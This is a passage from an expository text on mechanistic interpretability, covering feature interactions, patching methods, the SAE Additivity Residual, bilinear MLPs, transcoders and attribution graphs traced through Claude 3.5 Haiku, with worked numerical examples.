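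A few ReLUs can make the interaction nonzero. With inputs of 0 or 1, $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ computes AND, $1-\text{ReLU}(1-a-b)$ computes OR, and $\text{ReLU}(a+b)-2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. In the table, "removal" is the sum of the effects of removing each feature separately when both are present, and "restoration" is the sum of the effects of adding each one separately when both are absent.

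| | $y(0,0)$ | $y(1,0)$ | $y(0,1)$ | $y(1,1)$ | $I$ | Joint effect | Removal | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Removing one feature at a time counts the AND effect twice, because either removal destroys all of it. It misses the OR effect, because the remaining feature is enough to produce it. In general, the removal effects add up to the joint effect plus $I$, and the restoration effects add up to the joint effect minus $I$.

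### Two experiments that find different parts of a circuit

In circuit research, a clean run is one where the model gives the answer under study, and a corrupted run uses an altered prompt. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to remove components one at a time, and denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to restore them. An AND fails when either input is removed, but an OR still works with one input, so noising finds both inputs of an AND and neither input of an OR, while denoising does the reverse.

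A search that removes components one after another does slightly better. It discards whichever OR input it tests first, because removing that input changes nothing, and then keeps the other because the output now depends on it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tested three search methods on a toy transformer built with an OR gate, and none of them identified both inputs.

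Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose running both noising and denoising experiments and comparing the connections they find. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. They then tested GPT-2 Small on choosing between "Mary" and "John", removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, whereas removing two ADDER connections did much more. Removing a single OR connection did little, but that follows almost directly from how they chose the OR connections.

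A comparison with an earlier analysis of the same task gives more independent support for the labels. AND gates mostly joined attention heads that had different functions in the earlier analysis, and OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function. Circuits from the combined method also contained more of what the model relies on, since deleting one from GPT-2 damaged performance more than deleting an equally large circuit found by noising alone.

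The labels still depend on how many connections each experiment keeps. If noising keeps many more than denoising, some ADDER connections will be mislabeled as AND, so Chen and colleagues kept the same number in both experiments. The proportions of the three types also varied with the search method, from nearly equal shares to a large majority of ADDER connections, so they shouldn't be read as a property of GPT-2.

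### Interactions inside a single patching score

Even patching one component involves an interaction, because the component's effect can depend on the rest of the model. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, treat the component as the first "feature" and its bypass, meaning every route around it, as the second. Noising then measures $y(1,1)-y(0,1)$ and denoising measures $y(1,0)-y(0,0)$. The noising score minus the denoising score equals $I$.

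If the output is a smooth function of the residual stream, they show that

$$I = \delta_M^\top \bar H\,\delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are the changes in the component's and the bypass's outputs between the two runs, and $\bar H$ is the average matrix of second derivatives. A large interaction requires both changes to be large and the function between them to be curved. For the product $ab$, with both numbers changing by 1, the relevant second derivative is 1 and so is $I$.

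Similar prompts should therefore give similar noising and denoising scores, and they do. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, where the prompts differ in one word, the noising and denoising rankings of attention heads had a correlation of 0.996. On the Mary and John task, with a corrupted prompt that uses three different names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium.

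Some of the disagreement has a sensible explanation. Head 9 in layer 9 is a "name mover", which copies the right name to the output. Restoring it to the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, but removing it from the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.29, so $I$ is about −2.28. By contrast, removing a head that detects a repeated name lowers the logit difference, but restoring one has almost no effect because its contribution depends on other heads being active.

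A negative $I$ does not necessarily mean that a head is a backup for the name movers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested four heads that behave like name movers and that an earlier study had described as backups. Three of the four had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so their negative interactions must involve something else in the model. Another backup, head 2 in layer 10, had an interaction near zero with the rest of the model as a whole, but removing the name movers increased its effect from 0.05 to 0.31.

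Interactions between groups of heads can be even larger. Removing the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is present and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is absent, an interaction of +2.52.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this dependence to find backup heads. They measure each head's effect before and after removing the three main name movers, then rank heads by how much the effect grows. This increase includes every interaction between the head and the removed group, so they don't have to test each combination separately. The probability that a documented backup ranked above another head was 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best attribution method that used only the intact model. When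 they instead removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the probability was only 0.40, so the method is not just detecting heads that matter in a damaged model.

Gong and colleagues zeroed heads, whereas Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced them with values from another prompt. This difference may explain why the documented backups look more uniform in Gong and colleagues' study. The measured interaction can also depend on how strongly units are suppressed. In DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences, *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) compared removing two MLP units jointly with removing them separately. The joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects by 2.01 when the units were fully ablated, but by only 0.05 when they were partly suppressed.

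### More than two features

With three features, the interaction between two of them can depend on the third. For example, a majority vote outputs 1 if at least two of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1. When $c$ is 0, the output is $a$ AND $b$, so the interaction between $a$ and $b$ is +1. When $c$ is 1, the output is $a$ OR $b$, so their interaction is −1.

Harsanyi dividends, which come from game theory, deal with this by giving every combination of features its own term:

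$$I_S = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, y(L)$$

Here $y(L)$ is the output when only the features in $L$ are present. For a pair, the formula gives the interaction defined above, with all other features absent. In the majority vote, each single feature gets 0, each pair gets +1 and the triple gets −2, which add up to the full output of 1.

*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) proves that the dividends of all combinations inside any set add up to the output for that set. This holds for every function, so a perfect match is not evidence that the network computes its answer from those combinations. The number of terms is also a problem, since $n$ features have $2^n-1$ combinations. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) found that very few combinations have significant effects in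 trained networks, although it split the outputs into AND and OR terms using an objective that favours sparse results.

Shapley values compress the dividends into one number per feature. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) shows that they split each dividend equally among the features in its combination. Both inputs of an AND get 0.5, as do both inputs of an OR, so Shapley values can't distinguish the two.

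Interaction indices give each pair of features a single number by averaging the pair's interaction over the possible sets of other features present. *TT-FSI* (2026) lists several versions, including the Shapley interaction index, which weights each set by its size, and the Banzhaf index, which weights all sets equally. Both give 0 for every pair in the majority vote because the pair's interactions of +1 and −1 cancel.

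A three-way XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, shows another weakness. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) replaces absent inputs with random values. Knowing one or two inputs doesn't help predict the output, but knowing all three reduces the error from 0.5 to 0. The Shapley interaction index spreads this three-way effect over the pairs, giving each a value of size 0.25, while other indices give every pair 0. The paper therefore reports two numbers per pair, the largest positive interaction in any background and the largest negative one. Both would have size 1 for the majority vote.

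### The SAE Additivity Residual

Often the practical question is how badly a sum of separate feature effects predicts the output. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, answer it with the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR). For one prompt, the procedure is:

1. Take the activation $h$ at one layer and token position, and select the $K$ SAE features with the largest strengths.
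2. Choose a random subset $S$ of these features to keep, and subtract the others:

$$h(S) = h - \sum_{i \notin S} z_i d_i$$

3. Let the model continue from $h(S)$ and record a number $g(S)$, such as the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer.
4. Repeat this for many subsets, and fit a model that predicts $g(S)$ from the features present.

The SAE's error and all unselected features stay in the activation, so keeping all $K$ features gives exactly the original output. The first-order model is a constant plus one coefficient for each feature present. The pairwise model adds a coefficient for each pair of features present. $\text{SAR}_r$ is the share of the variance in $g$ left unexplained by the best model whose terms each involve at most $r$ features. If $\text{SAR}_1$ is 0.05, the best first-order model explains 95% of the variance.

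The main theorem connects this share to interactions. Suppose each feature stays with probability $p$, independently of the others. Let $s_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and let $u_i = (s_i - p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which has mean 0 and variance 1. For a group of features $B$, let $u_B$ be the product of their $u_i$. Then $g$ is a constant plus a sum of terms $c_B u_B$. The products for different groups are uncorrelated, so the variance $V$ of $g$ is the sum of the $c_B^2$. The best model of order $r$ keeps the terms with at most $r$ features, and its residual variance is the sum of $c_B^2$ over the larger groups.

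Working out $c_B$ means summing over which members of $B$ are present. For each member, presence contributes $+\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and absence contributes $-\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. These alternating signs produce the interaction among the members of $B$, written $\Delta_B g$, so

$$c_B = [p(1-p)]^{|B|/2}\;\mathbb{E}[\Delta_B g]$$

$$\text{SAR}_r = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{|B|>r}[p(1-p)]^{|B|}\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\Delta_B g]\big)^2$$

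where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over which other features are present. With two features and all subsets equally likely ($p = 1/2$), this reduces to $\text{SAR}_1 = I^2/(16V)$:

| | $V$ | $I^2/16$ | $\text{SAR}_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 3/16 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| OR | 3/16 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| XOR | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

For AND, the best first-order model is $-0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b$. It misses each of the four outputs by 0.25, so its mean squared error is 1/16, a third of the output's variance. For XOR, the best first-order model always predicts 0.5 and explains none of the variance.

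SAR squares the interactions, so AND and OR get the same score at $p = 1/2$. The score also depends on $p$, the probability of keeping each feature. At $p = 0.75$, $\text{SAR}_1$ falls to 1/7 for AND and rises to 3/5 for OR. The majority vote of three features has $\text{SAR}_1 = \text{SAR}_2 = 1/4$ at $p = 1/2$. Including pair terms doesn't reduce the value because each pair's interaction averages to zero over the third feature.

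### Nearly additive features in 18 settings

Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours, including agreement, factual recall and the Mary and John task, in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. For each prompt, they selected 16 features and sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, using 256 for fitting and 128 for testing. The median $\text{SAR}_1$ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082 across the 18 combinations of behaviour and model, so sums of single-feature effects explained most of the variation.

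They also tested whether this depends on using SAE features. They replaced the 16 vectors $z_i d_i$ with 16 random mixtures of them that span the same space and have the same sum, then kept or removed the mixtures instead. The SAE features had a lower median $\text{SAR}_1$ in all 18 settings. The gap was large for agreement in Mistral (0.022 against 0.120) but tiny for comparing numbers in the same model (0.065 against 0.066).

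Unusual activations may explain part of this gap. Removing SAE features multiplies each feature's strength by 0 or 1. The mixtures preserve both the sum and the sum of squares of these multipliers, so unless every multiplier is still 0 or 1, at least one must be negative or above 1. A negative multiplier gives an active feature a negative strength, which a standard SAE never assigns. The comparison shows that SAE features are better units than the mixtures for this kind of removal, but not that the model uses them as units.

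Pair terms improved the predictions in every setting. In the table, rank correlation compares the predicted and actual order of subsets left out of fitting. Regret is how far the subset with the best predicted output falls short of the actual best, as a share of the full range.

| Test | Single features | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 18 settings: rank correlation | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| 18 settings: regret | 0.027 | 0.005 |
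| MMLU-Pro steering: rank correlation | 0.587 | 0.779 |
| MMLU-Pro steering: unexplained variance | 0.642 | 0.389 |

A pairwise model has 137 coefficients instead of 17, so it might do better just because it is more flexible. To check this, the researchers replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 random three-feature terms. These models did worse than the pairwise ones in all 18 settings. The exact value of $\text{SAR}_2$ is less certain, since it still changed by about 21% when the number of fitting subsets rose from 224 to 256.

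The steering experiment used 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each added at a different layer. The researchers measured the model's accuracy under 1,024 combinations of these directions on 1,400 difficult multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Individual effects predicted the combined results much less well than in the removal experiment. This may be partly because accuracy changes only when one answer overtakes another, so even steady changes in the logits can look like interactions.

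The improvement from pairs was also uneven. Rank correlation rose in 10 of the 14 subject areas, most in chemistry (from 0.317 to 0.713), but fell in law (from 0.506 to 0.416). The overall result is still useful for combining steering directions. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found that some single features steered models towards the information in a prompt better alone than with all the others selected for the same purpose. It attributes this to neglected interactions.

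### Why additivity at one layer says little about the whole model

SAR measures how the rest of the model responds to features already present at one layer. If this response is linear over the tested activations, $\text{SAR}_1$ is exactly zero, regardless of how earlier layers computed the features. Suppose an early block computes $z = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ and the output is $3z + 2c$. The output is additive in $z$ and $c$, but $z$ is an AND of $a$ and $b$. A SAR test on $z$ and $c$ would find no interaction, but a test on $a$, $b$ and $c$ would find the one between $a$ and $b$.

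The main experiments used layers about two thirds to three quarters of the way through the models, where fewer nonlinear blocks remain. $\text{SAR}_1$ was lower at the later layer in eight of nine comparisons between early and late layers. For a copying task in Mistral, it fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. The random mixtures also became more additive in eight of the nine comparisons, so the trend is not specific to SAE features and partly reflects how little computation remains after the later layers.

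Smaller changes also look more additive, because a curved function is nearly straight over a short distance. When Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each feature's contribution, $\text{SAR}_1$ fell in eight of nine settings. The test covers only the selected features at one token position, so it would miss interactions with features that stay fixed elsewhere in the prompt.

### Adding interactions to the dictionary

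A standard SAE can represent "Starbucks" with a feature of its own, or as "star" plus "coffee". The second option gives the same sum whether the text is about the company or just mentions both things. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add products of feature strengths to the reconstruction:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i z_i a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\, c_{ijk}$$

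The vector $b_{ij}$ is a direction that appears only when features $i$ and $j$ are both active. The encoder, which computes the strengths, has the same form as in a standard SAE.

With 16,384 features there are over 100 million pairs, too many to give each pair its own vector. PolySAE gives each feature a short list of numbers, typically 64. It adds up the lists of the active features, weighted by their strengths, squares each entry, and maps the result back to activation space. For example, if "star" has the list (1, 2) and "coffee" has (3, −1), both at strength 1, their sum is (4, 1) and its square is (16, 1). Squaring the two lists separately and then adding them gives (10, 5), so the interaction is the difference, (6, −4). All pairs share the same final map, which keeps the extra parameters to about 3% in GPT-2 Small.

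Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAEs and standard SAEs on four language models with three sparsity methods. When they classified texts by a single feature, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 66 out of 100 for standard SAEs and 75 for PolySAEs. The strength of a pair's interaction had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the two features were active together, so the extra terms in PolySAEs don't just record which pairs are common. A language model judged 8,550 of 70,000 tested interactions to be highly interpretable.

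The evidence that activations contain these products is weaker. Reconstruction error fell in only 3 of the 12 comparisons and rose slightly in 7, even though the new terms make the decoder more flexible. In the steering experiment, GPT-2 wrote about the Keystone XL pipeline when the researchers added the ordinary feature directions for "canada" and "oil", $a_i + a_j$, without the interaction term. This suggests that training with interactions produces better single directions, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 uses $b_{ij}$. Even an accurate product term in the decoder would describe the activation rather than the computation that produced it.

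### Reading interactions from the weights

A bilinear MLP makes the multiplication part of the model itself. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input, $(w^\top x)(v^\top x)$, with no ReLU or similar function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show that the block's output along any chosen direction is then

$$y = x^\top Q x, \qquad Q = \sum_n \frac{u_n}{2}\left(w_n v_n^\top + v_n w_n^\top\right)$$

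where $u_n$ is neuron $n$'s weight on that direction. Two input features with directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ and strengths $z_1$ and $z_2$ have the interaction $2 z_1 z_2\, d_1^\top Q d_2$, whatever else the input contains. A ReLU offers no such guarantee. In $\text{ReLU}(a+b+c-1)$, the interaction between $a$ and $b$ is 1 when $c$ is 0, and 0 when $c$ is 1.

The matrix $Q$ can have millions of entries, so Pearce and colleagues split it into perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which gives $y = \sum_i \lambda_i (e_i^\top x)^2$. For a neuron that computes $ab$, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5:

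$$ab = \tfrac{1}{4}(a+b)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(a-b)^2$$

If only $a$ is 1, the two terms cancel. If both are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.

They found the same pattern in a small language model trained on children's stories. One output feature promotes positive words such as "good" after a negation such as "not". In the matrix for this feature, negation features interact strongly with features that promote negative words, but neither group has much effect alone. Two eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, stand out from the rest. Predictions from their eigenvectors alone have a correlation of 0.76 with the feature's strength on inputs where it is active. The researchers picked this circuit as an example, but most output features in three language models also had correlations above 0.75 with predictions from two eigenvectors.

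For one bilinear MLP block, these interactions can be computed exactly, without choosing a corrupted prompt or subset distribution. They still depend on the feature directions, which in deep models usually come from SAEs. Each further bilinear block doubles the degree of the polynomial, so two consecutive blocks can produce interactions among four features. Ordinary attention and normalisation add other nonlinearities, although *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes transformers whose attention also consists of products and reports comparable performance on language tasks.

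The method applies only to models trained with bilinear blocks. Pearce and colleagues found that these blocks perform as well as standard gated blocks given equal training time, and marginally worse given equal data. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) notes that they lag behind in some settings.

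## Tracing features through the layers with attribution graphs

Researchers can read the connections between features directly from the weights of a bilinear block, but most language models don't have such blocks. For each MLP block in these models, researchers can train a substitute that connects features by fixed weights. They then use the substitutes to draw a graph of how the features active on one prompt connect its words to the next token.

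### Why SAE features are hard to follow through an MLP block

An SAE feature is usually spread over many MLP neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. This makes it hard to generalize from patching results, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) illustrate in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Suppose patching on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP block activates some other feature after it. We still don't know whether English surnames would activate the later feature too, or whether Polish surnames would activate it on a different prompt.

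Gradients have the same limitation. In the tiny network with output $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, the gradient with respect to $a$ is 1 if $b$ is 1 and $a$ is positive, but 0 if $b$ is 0 and $a$ is below 1. A real block has thousands of neurons, and a different set is active on each input, so the measured connection between two SAE features changes with the input.

A transcoder imitates the block instead of rewriting an activation. It takes the block's input $x$ and computes

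$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

Each feature has two vectors. Its encoder vector $e_i$, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines how strongly the feature responds to the input. Its decoder vector $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is what the feature adds to the output. The only nonlinearity is now inside the features. Between one transcoder's output and a later transcoder's input, the residual stream only adds, so at the same token position feature $i$ contributes

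$$z_i\,(d_i^\top e_j)$$

to the input of a later feature $j$, if we leave normalisation aside. The strength $z_i$ depends on the prompt, but $d_i^\top e_j$ is the same for every prompt.

The fixed part can be informative by itself. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector of a feature in GPT-2 Small's first layer by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest products were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames. The researchers also rated 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. Transcoders therefore make connections easier to follow, apparently without making the features harder to interpret.

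### Features that write to several layers

Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer. When Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a separate transcoder for each layer to trace the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they found a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. To shorten such paths, they use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature receives input at one layer but can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With $x_\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y_\ell$ for the original MLP output, the equations are

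$$z_\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x_\ell), \qquad \hat y_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, z_k$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The loss is

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat y_\ell - y_\ell\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, z_{\ell,i}\big)$$

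where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ collects all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ in layer $\ell$. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty mostly depends on how many features are active. For example, $\tanh(3)$ is already 0.995, and doubling the strength of such a feature adds almost nothing to the penalty. This reduces the shrinkage that a penalty on the plain sum of strengths causes.

On the Copenhagen prompt, the cross-layer transcoder replaced the seven-step path with features in layer 1. In another comparison of graphs for the same prompt, the average path from the prompt to the answer fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. However, the original model may take the steps that the cross-layer features skip.

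Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

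### How well the replacement model matches the original

A replacement model uses the transcoder's output in place of every MLP block, while attention runs as usual. In the 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original about 50% of the time. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the two would probably agree more often on easy tokens. Still, small errors build up, because each layer's features receive a residual stream already changed by errors in earlier layers.

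A replacement model that gives a different answer half the time isn't a good basis for explaining the original's answers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a "local" replacement model for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention weights and normalisation scales.
2. Substitute the transcoder features for the MLP blocks. At every layer and token position, add the difference between the original MLP output and the transcoder's output as a constant error.
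3. Freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at their recorded values.

The local replacement model now gives exactly the original's activations and logits on this prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the errors would make up the whole difference even if the transcoder were useless. The match also holds only while nothing changes. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

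### Edges, pruning and grouping

An attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the errors and the most likely output tokens. Each edge from a feature $s$ to a later node $t$ has the value

$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where the virtual weight $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every linear route from the decoder vectors of $s$ to the encoder vector of $t$. Some routes run straight along the residual stream and others pass through attention heads. Freezing attention and normalisation makes all of them linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its input before the JumpReLU.

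Suppose a "Dallas" feature writes $(1, 0.5)$ and a later "Texas" feature has the encoder vector $(0.2, 0.6)$. The virtual weight is $0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5$. If the "Dallas" feature has strength 4, its edge is 2. If the only route instead went through an attention head that passes the vector on unchanged with an attention weight of 0.5, the edge would be 1. Here are all the inputs to the "Texas" feature, with the direct route and invented values for the rest:

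| Source | Strength | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "State" feature | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Error | – | – | 0.4 |
| Sum | | | 3.0 |

The edges don't measure the effect of removing a source feature. If the "Texas" feature's threshold is 0.5, removing the "State" feature lowers the "Texas" feature's strength from 3 to 2.4. If the threshold is 2.5, removing the "State" feature turns the "Texas" feature off. The edges are the same in both cases, even though in the second the "Texas" feature needs both "Dallas" and "State" to activate, something like an AND.

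A short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for the edges entering the same node, which gives a matrix $A$ of shares. A path's influence is the product of the shares along it. Adding up the paths of every length gives

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Each entry of $B$ is the total influence of one node on another. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. Because the method takes absolute values, two inputs of +5 and −4 both count as influential even though they nearly cancel.

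Finally, the researchers group similar features by hand into "supernodes". In a prompt where the model must complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D matters to the answer, so the researchers treat the three as one unit. Grouping is often necessary because a large dictionary splits concepts into many narrow features. For example, Haiku completes twelve prompts with "during", but no single feature is active on all twelve. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping and found no method that covered all the cases they needed, so the simple diagrams in their papers depend partly on the researchers' judgement.

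### What the replacement and completeness scores measure

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from errors, which nobody can interpret. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the words of the prompt. Paths that begin at an error node don't count toward this score. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that comes from features or embeddings, averaged over nodes in proportion to their influence on the output.

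Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error. That feature gets half its input from a token embedding and half from another error. The replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. For completeness, the output has weight 1 and the feature has weight 0.8, so the score is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.8} = 0.67$$

The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". For this prompt, the graph from the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, while the graph from separate transcoders for each layer had scores of 0.37 and 0.78. The paths in the second graph are longer, so errors can enter at more places, which lowers the replacement score much more than the completeness score.

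Researchers can also use completeness to measure how much a graph loses when it is pruned, by counting the removed nodes as errors. For an acronym prompt, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, while the default graph of 55 nodes had 0.70. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't score their hand-drawn diagrams, which leave out necessary but uninteresting features such as "this is a math problem".

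Both scores are computed from the graph alone. A transcoder that reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly by the wrong mechanism would score 1 on both, so the scores can't replace experiments on the original model.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might first identify Texas as the state and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

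In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which activate features that promote the word "Austin". "Capital" features activate a group labelled "say a capital", which also promotes "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses "Texas".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this on Haiku itself. After fixing their labels and groups, they inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal strengths. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model answered with other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital" directly, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

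Lindsey and colleagues then swapped the intermediate step. The same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" had produced a similar graph, with "California" features in the middle. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They made other swaps too, and needed stronger changes when the new place was not a US state.

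A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain "Sacramento", since the prompt still contained the word "Dallas". The "California" features might promote "Sacramento" without the "capital" features, but the inhibition experiments make this less likely. Together, the experiments are good evidence that Haiku has an intermediate step for the state and uses it here. They don't show how much of the answer normally comes through that step and how much through the shortcut. The interventions also pushed features to negative strengths, which a transcoder never assigns, so the concerns about unnatural activations apply here too.

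### What the interventions can and can't confirm

Some of the agreement between the graphs and the interventions is automatic because of how the interventions work. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and adding its decoder vectors at each one could count its effect twice, because the change in an early layer may already cause the change in a later one. The researchers instead compute the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers once, hold them fixed, and let the model run normally after that range. A change in one layer of the range therefore can't affect the MLP outputs of later layers within it.

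If the graph has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" and the "Texas" feature lies within the range, inhibiting "Dallas" must weaken "Texas", because the researchers apply the same linear weights that produced the edge. An experiment can contradict the graph only about what happens after the range, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the effect on the model's output as the most important check.

Several choices also make a test easier to pass. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once and tried several ranges of layers, keeping the range with the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values because setting them to zero didn't change the answer enough. They suspect this is because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

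They also ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph and measured how much the later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. In another test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers, so a graph is less reliable for effects that pass through many layers.

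The published examples are also a selection. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Sometimes errors obscure the mechanism they want to trace. For example, when a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and Haiku refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't tell where the refusal came from.

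Sometimes the explanation depends on an inactive feature. When Haiku recognises a name such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress its "can't answer" features. A graph normally includes only active features, so the researchers found the suppressed ones by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

### What frozen attention leaves out

Because the attention weights are frozen, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options, but it didn't show why the model chose that letter over "A" or "C".

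Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by splitting up the attention scores. A head scores an earlier token (the "key") from the position that is collecting information (the "query") by computing $x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k$, where the two vectors are the residual stream at the two positions and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix. If SAEs rewrite both vectors as sums of features, the score becomes

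$$\sum_i\sum_j z_i^{q}\, z_j^{k}\,\big(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\big) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Each term is a product of the strengths of one query feature and one key feature, much like an interaction in a bilinear MLP block. The split is exact for a standard attention head if normalisation is frozen. Some models rotate the query and key vectors according to their positions, which requires an adjustment.

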